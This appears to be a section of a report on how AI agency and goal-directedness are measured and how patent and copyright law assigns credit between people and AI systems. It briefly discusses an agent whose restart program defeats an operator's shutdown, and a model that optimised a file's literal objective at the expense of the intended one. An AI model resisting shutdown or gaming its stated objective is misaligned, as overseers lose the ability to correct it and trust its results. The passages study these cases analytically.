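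Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as adapting. A mechanical mouse with a cheese sensor turns left or right depending on the smell, always following the same rule. It adapts if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

This shows that measuring agency requires prior choices, but Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that these choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because physicists can convert a figure from one frame to another. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rules, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame to future work. For now, two researchers who disagree about a thermostat's agency may not be able to tell whether their disagreement is about the thermostat or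 only about the frame.

One could reply that some frames are better because they reveal what is really there. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if treating a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that the system is an agent. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as a possible way to choose between frames but don't settle on it.

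*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines an organism's goal-directedness as upkeep that favours its own survival. A bacterium that stops repairing itself dies whether or not anyone is watching, so it seems to have at least one goal that no observer gave it. Most AI systems have nothing comparable. A language model, for example, doesn't decay when it stops working on a task. This definition would make agency less observer-dependent for bacteria, but it wouldn't help much with measuring agency in AI.

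### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model that someone used to describe it. They direct three examples at the maximum entropy measure:

- **No cheese.** If the maze contains no cheese, no strategy is better than any other. A mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as it can, so it looks the same as a mouse pursuing cheese.
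- **The stone.** A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is also as good as possible.
- **The black hole.** A black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

MacDermott and colleagues score predictions against a random guess, so they don't count every best-possible behaviour as goal-directed. These cases would defeat a definition that did. If nothing the mouse does affects its utility, the only maximum entropy policy is the random one, and each left-or-right choice scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/2) = 0. MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect therefore covers the missing cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it may cover the stone. They object that 0 is also the highest score available in a maze without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. They are right that the behaviours are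 equal, but this is because none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

The black hole case is less clear, because the mouse's move affects which side it falls in from. The proof requires only that every policy has the same average utility, so the score is still 0 if both sides are worth the same. An observer whose utility function values the two sides differently could get a positive score. Here the score depends on the observer's variables, a limitation that MacDermott and colleagues had already acknowledged.

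Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure, which compares a system's result with what its abilities allow, might work better. But in all three cases, a system that uses all its abilities does no better than one acting at random. The formula then divides zero by zero and gives no score, which may be the most sensible result.

A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze presumably wants cheese, yet it scores 0 for cheese. To detect that goal, a researcher would have to put some cheese back or think of measuring how thoroughly the mouse searches.

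### Which goal, and whose

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to any goal produces another possible goal, and the behaviour observed so far may fit both. They also ask whether legal rights to cheese would satisfy a goal of obtaining it.

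Experiments can settle some of these questions. If someone swaps the cheddar for mozzarella and the mouse loses interest, it didn't want just any cheese. The maximum entropy measure can also favour a narrower description, as it did in the cliff grid, where the nearest goal squares explained the policy better than the whole goal area. But the search could cover only goals about squares, because those were the variables the researchers had supplied.

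Nobody can run every experiment, either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in new surroundings, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides it. But *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an observer can recover such a model, with bounded error, from a sufficiently general agent. The recovered model shows how the agent expects the world to respond, but not what the agent wants.

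A language model's behaviour is harder to interpret than an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people are fairly sure what drives animals, so they can work out an animal's beliefs from its actions. For example, a hungry dog that walks past a full bowl probably hasn't noticed it. A language model that gives a wrong answer might not know the right one, or might not be trying to give it. An observer who is unsure about both its beliefs and its goals can explain the same behaviour in many ways.

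The problem is harder with two mice in the maze. Suppose each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the other's best move depends on which. Each decision depends on the other, so the arrows in the causal diagram form a loop, which the standard models don't allow. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the work grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and the observer has to assume from the start whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

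Much of this difficulty is computational. Next month's weather is also extremely hard to calculate, but it doesn't depend on who calculates it. An observer could simplify the problem by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings. But the observer would then be choosing where to draw the boundary, and that choice would hide the bluff if the second mouse was responding to the first one's strategy.

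### Looking inside the system

If researchers could find a goal inside a network, they might not have to rely on how an observer describes the network's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this will work. Different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow".

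They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained probes, which are separate and usually smaller programs used to read information out of a network, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

This is weak evidence against probing in general, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of probe may explain the result. Reordering a network's units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does, so raw weights are difficult to probe. Researchers more often probe activations, the values a network computes while processing a particular input.

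*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used a model's activations as well as its behaviour to evaluate goal-directedness. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, 300 grids drawn in text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no internal walls to full mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids, 79% on the largest, and 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

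The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a wrong move came from a different goal or from misreading the grid. The researchers therefore trained probes to reconstruct, from the model's activations, how it represented the contents of each square. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On grids where it identified 76%, a simpler linear probe identified only 39%. Even on the largest grids, the better probe's estimates of the goal's and the model's positions were less than two steps off on average, though it was poor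 at finding walls.

The researchers used these reconstructed maps to check whether each move made sense given what the model apparently believed. On average, 82.5% of its moves were best moves on the reconstructed map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain a substantial share of the failures, and that those failures therefore aren't evidence that the model wasn't pursuing the goal.

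The true share is probably smaller. There are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some mistakes will look correct on a faulty map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one. Most moves that looked wrong on the reconstructed grid were right on the real one, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed.

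Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about the grid, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it correctly predicted the first five moves only 7% of the time, but guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The model therefore seems to have had at least a rough plan.

The causal evidence is the weakest. The researchers copied activations from one run into another in which the goal or the model's position was different. Copying them at a single layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 attempts, while copying them at every layer always changed it. So a probe can read information from a layer even when altering that layer alone has no effect on what the model does.

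The study also relied on categories the researchers chose. They told the model what the goal was and trained the probe to look for goals, walls and open squares. If the model was pursuing something they hadn't thought of, the probe had no category for it.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found stronger causal evidence in a different model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They gave it lists of small programming tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome and then counting its vowels. They looked for attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) that carried the next task. A probe using 122 of these heads could usually generate a description of the task before the model began it. In a further test, the researchers made a broader set of 250 heads read the instructions from a different prompt. The model switched to the other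 prompt's task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages.

The model did not seem to hold on to its goal, though. It apparently kept rereading the instructions, comparing them with the code so far, and working out what remained. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on the theory of goals. Some philosophers think an agent must keep a single intention in place until it has finished, a requirement this model fails, but others would count the model because they allow an agent to retrieve its goal whenever it needs it. The result also raises the question of boundaries again, because much of the goal was in the prompt, which an observer can count as part of the system or part of its surroundings.

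Observers still need a frame to interpret even detailed evidence from inside a model, but such evidence narrows their disagreement. Two researchers with different theories of goals would both expect the model to change tasks when someone swaps the instructions, and for many safety purposes that prediction matters more than the label they apply.

### Frames fixed by law

Courts face a similar problem, since who invented something also depends on what they examine, when, and by what standard. They handle this by fixing most of these choices in advance.

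| Choice | American patent law | American copyright law | Maximum entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | The invention as the patent's claims define it | The expression, not the idea | Whichever actions and outcomes the researcher selects |
| When | At conception | When someone creates the work | During the observed behaviour |
| Compared with what | What ordinary skill could supply | A minimal amount of creativity | A random guess |
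| Where the boundary goes | Around a human being, with any AI system as a tool | Around a human author, with machines as tools | Wherever the researcher puts it |

The claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. The last row is the legal equivalent of Bohr's stick, because the USPTO groups an AI system with the person who uses it, no matter how much the system does.

For joint inventors, the Pannu factors add two more standards of comparison. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a contribution must be significant compared with the full invention, and must do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art.

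Other countries use different tests for inventorship. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) notes that contributing to a single claim may be enough to make someone an inventor. In Britain, a would-be joint inventor must prove a contribution to the inventive concept behind the claim, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords clarifies rules of law and procedure in patent entitlement disputes* (2007). *Yeda Research and Development Company Ltd v Rhone-Poulenc Rorer International Holdings Inc* quotes an earlier warning by a British judge against splitting a combination into elements and asking who supplied each one.

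Suppose one engineer devises a new drone wing and another adds a clever folding hinge, which appears only in claim 12 of the patent. The second engineer could be a joint inventor under the single-claim approach. A British court might decide that the inventive concept was the wing and leave her out, even though her work was the same. Legal inventorship is therefore also relative to a frame, but this causes little trouble within one country because everyone there has to use the same frame.

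Even with a fixed frame, the answer may be unclear. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that when a person and an AI system keep adapting to each other, it may be unclear where conception took place. According to *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, the rules may also seem to work better than they do because applicants in most countries don't have to disclose how an invention came about. Safety researchers need that kind of information.

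Alignment researchers could still borrow the practice of choosing the frame before looking at the results. Otherwise a developer could try several boundaries and report whichever made its system look least like an agent. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar approach in its proposed operational definition of agenthood. Researchers using it specify what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and compare systems only when those choices match.

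Researchers shouldn't justify their choice of a frame for measuring agency the way courts justify their choices. Judges and legislators choose the moment of conception because it suits their system for allocating patents, and no experiment could show that they chose the wrong moment. But if a frame for measuring agency implies that a system has no goals, and the system then works around every obstacle to reach the same outcome, the frame is a bad one and researchers should change it.

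Suppose an AI agent consists of a language model, a file of stored notes, and a program that restarts the model whenever it stops. Someone wants to know whether the agent will keep working after an operator tries to shut it down. Tests of the model alone might show no resistance, even though the restart program brings it back every time. Drawing the agent's boundary around all three parts gives the right prediction. If the question is instead whether training gave the model a dangerous goal, the boundary should exclude the restart program, because an engineer wrote it and it would restart a harmless model just as reliably.

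## Whether human and machine contributions can be separated

The US patent office can treat a person and their AI system as a single unit, which lets it decide who gets the credit without working out which of them did what. Some lawyers and researchers think that good records, or the right formula, can show which parts came from the human. Others think nobody can recover that information once a person and a system have worked together closely enough. Anyone who wants to use a machine's share of the work as evidence about the machine must first identify that share.

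### The Pannu factors

American courts have long had to sort out who did what when several people invent something together. Their test comes from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 Federal Circuit ruling about an artificial lens for the eye. A joint inventor must:

- contribute in some significant way to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice;
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality, compared with the full invention; and
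- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

These factors set a threshold and don't assign shares. Two people who meet it are both inventors, even if one did nine-tenths of the work, and the law presumes that they own the patent together.

In February 2024 the patent office applied the factors to people working with AI, much as if the system were a co-inventor who could not be named. Each claim needed a significant contribution from at least one human, and examiners were to reject any claim without one. In one of the office's examples, two people ask an AI system for an original design for a remote-controlled car's transaxle, the part that carries the motor's power to the wheels. They are not inventors if they simply accept the design, because they supplied only a general goal, but they can be if they experiment with it and change it significantly.

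Under the 2024 guidance, someone who built a prompt around a specific problem to draw out a particular solution might have contributed enough to qualify as an inventor. Recognizing that the output was an invention was not necessarily enough, especially if its usefulness would be apparent to anyone with ordinary skill.

The office withdrew this approach in November 2025 because it thought the Pannu factors did not apply when one person works alone with an AI system. The factors determine which of several people are inventors, and an AI system isn't a person, so in these cases there is no potential joint inventor.

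This reasoning removes the comparison between human and machine contributions. In 2024, examiners had to ask how much a person had added to something a machine had partly made. Now, for someone working alone, they ask only whether that person conceived the whole invention. The new test is stricter on paper, because conceiving a significant part used to be enough, but it may be more lenient in practice, because someone who learned the whole idea from the machine can still describe it.

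### Fortress Iron and the missing inventor

Under American law, contributing to a single claim of a patent can make someone a joint inventor, so lawyers determine inventorship claim by claim and then combine the names into one list. Leaving an inventor off that list can invalidate the patent.

*Fortress Iron L.P. v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, concerned a railing made of vertical cables. In 2013 Fortress's owner, Matthew Sherstad, had the idea of selling it as a pre-assembled panel. His employee Kevin Burt sketched a design with round fittings on the cables, but it did not stop the cables from rotating when tightened. Hua-Ping Huang, who worked for the Chinese company that monitored Fortress's factories, suggested square fittings in square openings. His colleague Alfonso Lin suggested ways to strengthen the structure. The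 final design used Huang's and Lin's ideas, but the two patents named only Sherstad and Burt as inventors.

The omission emerged after Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement. Fortress added Lin, but Huang had left his job in 2016 without giving an address. A court can add a missing inventor only after notifying everyone concerned and giving them a chance to be heard. Fortress argued that Huang was not concerned, because under Chinese law his rights belonged to his employer, which had transferred them to Fortress. Judge Cristal Brisco held that an omitted inventor is concerned whether or not he owns any rights in the patent. Since Fortress could not notify Huang, it could not correct the patents, and she ruled both invalid.

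The Federal Circuit upheld her ruling on 2 April 2026. Fortress had argued that naming one true inventor was enough, since the statute grants a patent to "whoever" invents something. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026), the court replied that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all." Judge Lourie, who had dissented in part in the AZT case, wrote the opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) quotes his general rule that a patent is invalid if it lists its inventors incorrectly and the law provides no way to correct it.

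Fortress's lawyers, Storm and May (2026), asked the court to reconsider in *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*. They argued that the ruling gives every co-inventor a "de facto kill switch", because someone who has signed away all their rights could still refuse to be named as an inventor. They also reported that Fortress had since found Huang and asked the patent office to add him. The office had not granted those requests when the lawyers filed the petition in May.

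Nobody in this case had trouble separating the contributions. Ten years after the work, both sides agreed on who had thought of the square fittings. Fortress conceded that the fittings were a "not insignificant contribution", which is almost the wording of the Pannu test. Although everybody knows a square peg won't turn in a square hole, Huang had applied this to a problem that Burt's design had not solved.

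If an AI system, rather than Huang, had suggested the same square fittings, no inventor would have been missing, because American law does not recognize a machine as an inventor. Under the 2024 guidance, Sherstad and Burt would probably still have qualified as inventors, because they contributed the panel on which the fittings depend. Under the 2025 notice, the office could treat the suggestion as help from a tool. Fortress might therefore have kept the two patents it lost because Huang was not named as an inventor.

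The harder case is a claim to which no human made an inventive contribution. Suppose people conceived the first eleven claims of a patent and an AI system conceived the twelfth. The names on the patent would be correct for the first eleven claims. *Fortress Iron* doesn't quite imply that the patent is invalid beyond repair. The railing patents in that case failed because they left out someone whom the law regards as an inventor, and the law doesn't regard an AI system as one. An anonymous commenter on the IPWatchdog article argued that the ruling does invalidate such a patent, because the AI system is a co-inventor whom nobody can add.

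The twelfth claim would still be at risk, since nobody the law recognizes as an inventor came up with it. American law generally judges the validity of each claim separately, so a court might invalidate that claim and leave the rest. *Fortress Iron* doesn't decide this, but it suggests that changing the list of inventors couldn't save the claim. Fortress could look for Huang, but the owner of this patent would have nobody to look for and would have to drop or rewrite the claim. Companies accused of infringement would also have good reason to demand records of the inventors' conversations with AI systems, just as Digger had reason to find out about Huang.

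### Measuring the human share in bits

A court may only need to know whether a person's contribution passes a threshold, but universities and publishers might want to know how much of a text came from a person. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this with information theory, in which a less probable text contains more information. The result of a fair coin toss contains one bit of information, and each additional bit halves the probability.

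A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Xie and colleagues do this twice, once without the human's input and once with it:

total information = −log₂(probability of the output without the input)

remaining information = −log₂(probability of the output given the input)

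human contribution = (total information − remaining information) ÷ total information

Suppose a paragraph contains 200 bits of information without the prompt. Once the model has the prompt, the paragraph is much less surprising and contains 150 bits. The 50-bit difference is the information that the prompt and the paragraph share, so the human contribution is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%.

The researchers tested the formula on texts with different amounts of human contribution. They collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, patent abstracts and abstracts of academic papers, then had language models polish the full text or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject. For patents, the original abstracts averaged about 172 words, the summaries 60, the titles nine and the subjects four. The scores fell in the expected order, with polished texts highest and texts written from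 a subject lowest. Asking for news in a formal, informal, objective or storytelling style made little difference to the scores.

Three human annotators also judged which case in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution. They agreed with the formula on 95.93% of the pairs, but the researchers had made agreement easier by including only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Most of the disagreements were over pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The comparisons also test only the order of the scores, so they don't show that a text scoring 50% has twice as much human contribution as one scoring 25%.

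Many commercial systems don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs, so the researchers used two open models to score text from other systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found the same order. They also scored real conversations with ChatGPT. The human contribution was 92.86% in one where the user wanted a text edited or rewritten, and 16.14% in another where the user wanted help with creative writing.

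Another version of the method needs only the finished text. It estimates the least information a human must have supplied for a model to have plausibly written the text, and its results matched the annotators' on 92.87% of the same pairs. Some estimates were below zero, which the researchers take to mean that a model could have written the text with almost no human help. A method like this might appeal to claimants who have lost their records, as in the Prague and Beijing image cases, but this one works only on text. It also can't show how a particular text was written, since a person may have carefully written something that a model could easily have produced.

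### Few bits and a decisive idea

The second Pannu factor also compares a contribution with the whole, but it concerns the contribution's quality. The formula measures how much the input helps to predict the wording, so it is not a numerical version of the factor.

If Burt had asked a language model to write a full description of the railing and had added, "Make the fittings square," that instruction might have accounted for 20 of the description's 1,000 bits. It would score 2%, even though it contained the idea that stopped the cables from turning. A person who pasted in five pages about ordinary railings and asked the model to polish them might score 90% without having invented anything. A short prompt generally can't account for many bits, because it can't share more information with the output than it contains.

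The formula can also overstate a person's contribution. Suppose a system always answers a request for an AIDS drug with the same description of AZT. The request fully predicts the description, so the remaining information is zero and the human contribution is 100%, even though the person who typed the request had only a goal. The formula credits people with whatever their input makes predictable, including information that the machine contained and they didn't have.

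The formula partly reflects the third Pannu factor. Well-known material is usually easy for a model to predict, so it contains few bits, and adding a little of it to an original idea may not change the score much. But if a whole text is commonplace, the shared and total information both shrink, and their ratio can stay high.

Xie and colleagues' measure does not count choices between outputs. Picking one image out of four conveys two bits if each is equally likely to be chosen, so 624 such choices would convey 1,248 bits. Jason Allen's selections could therefore have carried a good deal of information, even though the Copyright Office gave them little weight. That would not show that any of them was creative. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that editing, selecting and compiling may matter for copyright, and they warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality.

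These are good reasons to keep the formula out of a patent dispute, but they don't show that contributions are inseparable. In the railing example, anyone who reads the prompt can see where the square fittings came from without counting bits.

### When person and system adapt to each other

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang think that reading the record will often fail to separate the contributions. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, they argue that people and modern AI agents influence each other so much that attributing particular elements of the result to either becomes practically impossible, which they call "unmappability". They say this happens because the agent chooses its steps partly at random, each response depends on the conversation so far, and the agent picks up preferences its user never stated.

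One of their examples is a scholar who uses an AI research agent and has often mentioned comparative constitutional law. The agent starts adding foreign cases to its reports without being asked. The idea of including them could be the agent's, because it took the initiative, or the scholar's, because the agent was extrapolating from her interests. The agent's reports have also shaped what she asks for next.

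Mukherjee and Chang think human and machine contributions were easier to separate with older image generators, because the person supplied the prompts and chose among the results while the system only made pictures. This division let the Copyright Office separate the text of *Zarya of the Dawn* from its images. They doubt that the Office could say how much input from the comic's creator would be enough for copyright if she had instead developed the images in a long conversation with an AI system.

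They argue that better records would not solve the problem, because a log shows what each side wrote and when, but not where an idea originated. This seems right, but the log is more useful than they suggest, because much of what an agent has picked up about its user is stored as text, which an experimenter can remove. One could delete the scholar's remarks about comparative law, rerun the agent 100 times, and count how often it cites foreign cases. If the count fell from 90 with her remarks to 5 without them, the remarks made the difference, but if it stayed at 90, the agent would have cited foreign cases anyway.

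Such a test would show what caused the foreign cases to appear, not who thought of them. The scholar's interests might have caused the agent to cite a case she had never heard of. The test also works only on the agent, because nobody can delete the agent's reports from the scholar's memory and find out what she would have asked for without them. So Mukherjee and Chang's argument is stronger for the machine's contribution to the human than for the human's contribution to the machine.

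Their evidence from actual disputes is mixed. They cite the Copyright Office's description of Allen's picture as containing "inextricably merged, inseparable contributions" from human and machine. But the Office also asked Allen to disclaim the material Midjourney generated, so it must have thought he could identify that material well enough to describe it.

### Treating the contributions as equivalent

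A rule that depends on separating human and AI contributions won't work if nobody can separate them. Mukherjee and Chang propose "functional equivalence", which means treating both kinds of contribution as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility. They don't claim that people and machines are morally equal, and all the rights would go to humans or to the organizations that commission the work.

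| | Copyright | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the credit | The person who directed the work, or the organization that commissioned it | The people who directed the AI-assisted work, checked the result and reduced it to practice |
| When the rule applies | When reasonable record-keeping fails to separate the contributions, unless clear evidence shows that the AI worked without meaningful human direction | Even if the AI system supplied the decisive insight |
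| What they have to provide | The name of the person in charge, records such as prompts and edits, and a statement that a human reviewed and approved the work | An explanation of how the invention works and how to reproduce it, and disclosure of any material use of AI |

The patent rule would need new legislation in the United States, because it drops conception as the test. The two people who asked for a transaxle could be its inventors if they also checked the design and built it. Thaler would have a reasonable claim to the fractal container if he had verified that it worked. He would have more difficulty claiming his picture, because he had told the Copyright Office that a machine created it autonomously.

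A court in Shenzhen, China, reasoned somewhat like this in 2019, when it protected a news article written by Tencent's software because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, the templates and the conditions that triggered the software. Another partial precedent is Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which treated whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. But that rule was for works without a human author, so applying it still required deciding whether a work had one.

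Human and machine contributions are sometimes easy to tell apart, as when a novelist writes ten chapters and an AI system writes the eleventh from a one-line prompt. Mukherjee and Chang accept that many works are like this. The law could keep the present rules for those works and use a different rule for the rest. Mukherjee and Chang reply that this only moves the argument to whether a work is separable. Lawyers would split works into fragments to qualify for one rule, or claim that a single blended passage made the whole work inseparable. Similar works would then be treated differently because of the "happenstance of traceability".

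But Mukherjee and Chang's own copyright rule seems to have the same problem, because it applies only when records fail to separate the contributions. A novelist with clear records could lose protection for the eleventh chapter, while one who had passed every sentence back and forth with the system could claim the whole book. Requiring records reduces the incentive to blend contributions but doesn't remove it, since anyone can blend them and document the process faithfully. Mukherjee and Chang could avoid the problem by always giving the person in charge rights to the whole work. That would be easy to administer, but it would credit people for chapters that the records show a machine wrote.

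They also worry that rewarding whoever directs the AI, as they propose, could produce large numbers of patents in narrow fields and fewer breakthroughs if AI makes some kinds of invention cheap and predictable. They fear that systems trained on existing works would make culture more uniform.

Despite their doubts about tracing, Mukherjee and Chang would like researchers to estimate human and machine shares statistically, using information theory, causal models and Shapley values. A participant's Shapley value is the average value that participant adds across every possible order of joining. Mukherjee and Chang don't expect perfect attribution, but they think courts could use such estimates the way courts already use statistics in discrimination cases.

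Suppose a design is worth 10, the AI system alone would have produced one worth 6, and the human alone would have produced nothing. If the human is counted first, she adds 0 and the system adds 10. If the system is counted first, it adds 6 and she adds 4. Her share is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2, and the system's is the average of 10 and 6, which is 8.

This method handles entangled contributions better than counting bits does, because nobody has to assign each sentence or component to one side. But someone must estimate what each side would have produced alone, which is difficult when the person has spent months working with the system, and decide what makes a design valuable. If neither side could have produced anything alone, each gets exactly half the credit, whatever they did. A program that generates random designs for an expert to choose from would get the same share as a system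 that worked out the design itself and needed a human only to build it.

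## The legal and technical tests applied to the same systems

Even a perfect record of who contributed each idea to a project might not show who was pursuing a goal. The NIH scientists in the AZT case, for example, shared the inventors' goal but had no part in the conception. If the legal tests and the formal definitions of agency track different properties, some systems should pass one and fail the other; otherwise, the two should usually agree about the same system.

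### Choosing the means and choosing the end

American patent law gives credit for the means of reaching a goal, such as a particular drug, and none for the goal itself, such as treating a disease. Alignment researchers mostly look for a system's goal, because it helps them predict what the system will do when its usual means stop working.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes autonomy in means, where a system pursues a goal that may come from somebody else, from autonomy in ends, where it generates its own goals. The paper calls the first functional agency and treats the second as a stronger condition. Its definition of functional agency, adapted from Kenton and colleagues, has three conditions: the system acts toward an objective using information from its surroundings, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts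 when that relation changes so that its performance doesn't suffer. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grip after one of its parts becomes less responsive has a degree of functional agency, even though it didn't choose its task.

People who use AI for research often divide the work this way, choosing the goal and leaving the method to the model. For *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra files that each contained an objective and some constraints. Rybin's prompt requested the best possible bounds on the answer and instructed the model to design its own algorithms. Ten of the problems came from a standard library and had remained unsolved after nine years of work with other software. The model spent about half an hour on each problem, using search methods, proofs and existing programs.

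Another of Rybin's tasks shows why the goal still matters. The model had to adjust an image-recognition network to minimize its error on the training images plus a penalty for large internal settings. It improved this score without the standard training methods, and the network classified every training image correctly. But the network classified only about 70% of new images correctly, compared with 85% for a baseline. People usually train such networks to classify new images, whereas the model had pursued the objective in the file. A court that examined only the model's method would have no reason to notice that the two goals differed.

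Another difference is that a conception has to be settled, whereas an agent has to change what it does when circumstances change. In the CRISPR dispute, the patent tribunal counted the California scientists' repeated changes to their system against them. Someone measuring agency could treat the same laboratory records as good evidence of a goal, because the scientists kept adjusting their method to reach one outcome.

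The same thing can be a means for one person and an end for another, though. For a drug company, AZT is a means of treating AIDS, but for a chemist whose job is to make AZT cheaply, it is the end. AI agents set themselves ends of this kind whenever they break a large task into smaller ones. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* describes a hypothetical agent that is asked to write a climate report and shifts its focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adaptation because of what it finds in recent scholarship. The agent chose this narrower objective within the user's broad task. A patent lawyer would still consider the new focus only a general goal, while an alignment researcher would want to know whether the agent drops it when the user objects.

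### The nearest formal counterparts

Most of the criteria that courts use have only a loose counterpart in the formal definitions, and some have none.

| Legal criterion | Nearest formal counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Definite solution | None, although researchers can look for a plan inside a system | Conception concerns an idea, and agency concerns how a system behaves |
| Control | Causal influence, meaning whether the result would change if the instructions did | Courts examine the human's control over the result, not the machine's |
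| Foreseeability | A model of what each action leads to | In copyright, surprise is only evidence about where a detail came from |
| Selection | Choices that a utility function predicts better than chance | Choices can reveal a goal without being creative |
| Recognition | None; the closest is stopping once an outcome is guaranteed | People can recognize an invention they were never looking for |
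| Intent to merge | Ward and colleagues' definition of intention | The law may also count foreseen side effects, or require consciousness |
| Personhood | None | The definitions can apply to anything, including a company |

The closest match, intent to merge, matters only for joint works, while personhood, which decided nearly all the DABUS cases, has no counterpart.

The legal and technical tests can treat selection very differently, as Jason Allen's picture shows. Suppose he chose one of Midjourney's four images after each of his 624 prompts. Those choices did little to make him an author, but on MacDermott and colleagues' measure they could be overwhelming evidence that he was after a particular kind of picture. Each choice among four options can add at most ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score for a goal, so 624 choices could add as much as about 865.

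### Verdicts on five systems

The legal verdicts in the table are judgments about whether each system supplied what a human inventor or author would have had to supply, under rules that courts made for people. They leave out the rule that an inventor must be a natural person, because that rule reveals nothing about the systems themselves. No court has reached these verdicts. The technical verdicts rest on evidence of varying quality.

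| System | Did it supply a definite solution? | Did it pursue a goal? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | No | No, unless its designers count as part of it | Published analyses of how thermostats work |
| DABUS, as Thaler describes it | Yes | Unclear | Thaler's untested account |
| An image generator given one prompt | A definite picture, but no settled idea | Little sign of it | The Copyright Office's examples; the verdict on goals is an inference |
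| A research agent given a broad question | Sometimes | Probably, during the task | A benchmark and a legal article's description; no test of intention |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on minimum spanning trees | Probably | Probably, during the task | The researchers' statement and later work; the verdict on goals is an inference |

Miehling and colleagues rate a thermostat as purely reactive, with no model of outcomes and no adaptation. It doesn't represent how heating works, because its design and ordinary physics make that unnecessary. It proposes nothing that a skilled person could build. Whoever thought of its switching rule may have conceived an invention, but the thermostat only carries out the rule. The legal and technical tests agree, but this is weak evidence that they measure the same property, because almost any test of inventing or agency would exclude a thermostat.

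**DABUS.** Thaler says DABUS found a solution without having a problem to solve. If its output described the fractal container completely and the idea stayed the same, DABUS met the AZT judges' requirements except for having a mind. It is much less clear whether DABUS had a goal. The "hot buttons" that triggered its rewards might have given it one, and an experimenter could test this by replacing them and seeing whether its ideas changed. But Thaler said that training had halted before the free-running period. If so, the finished system might have kept producing the same kinds of ideas after the replacement, just as a finished thermostat keeps its rule after an electrician rewires the heater. Both conclusions would be weaker if, as George and Walsh argue, a human mentor steered the search.

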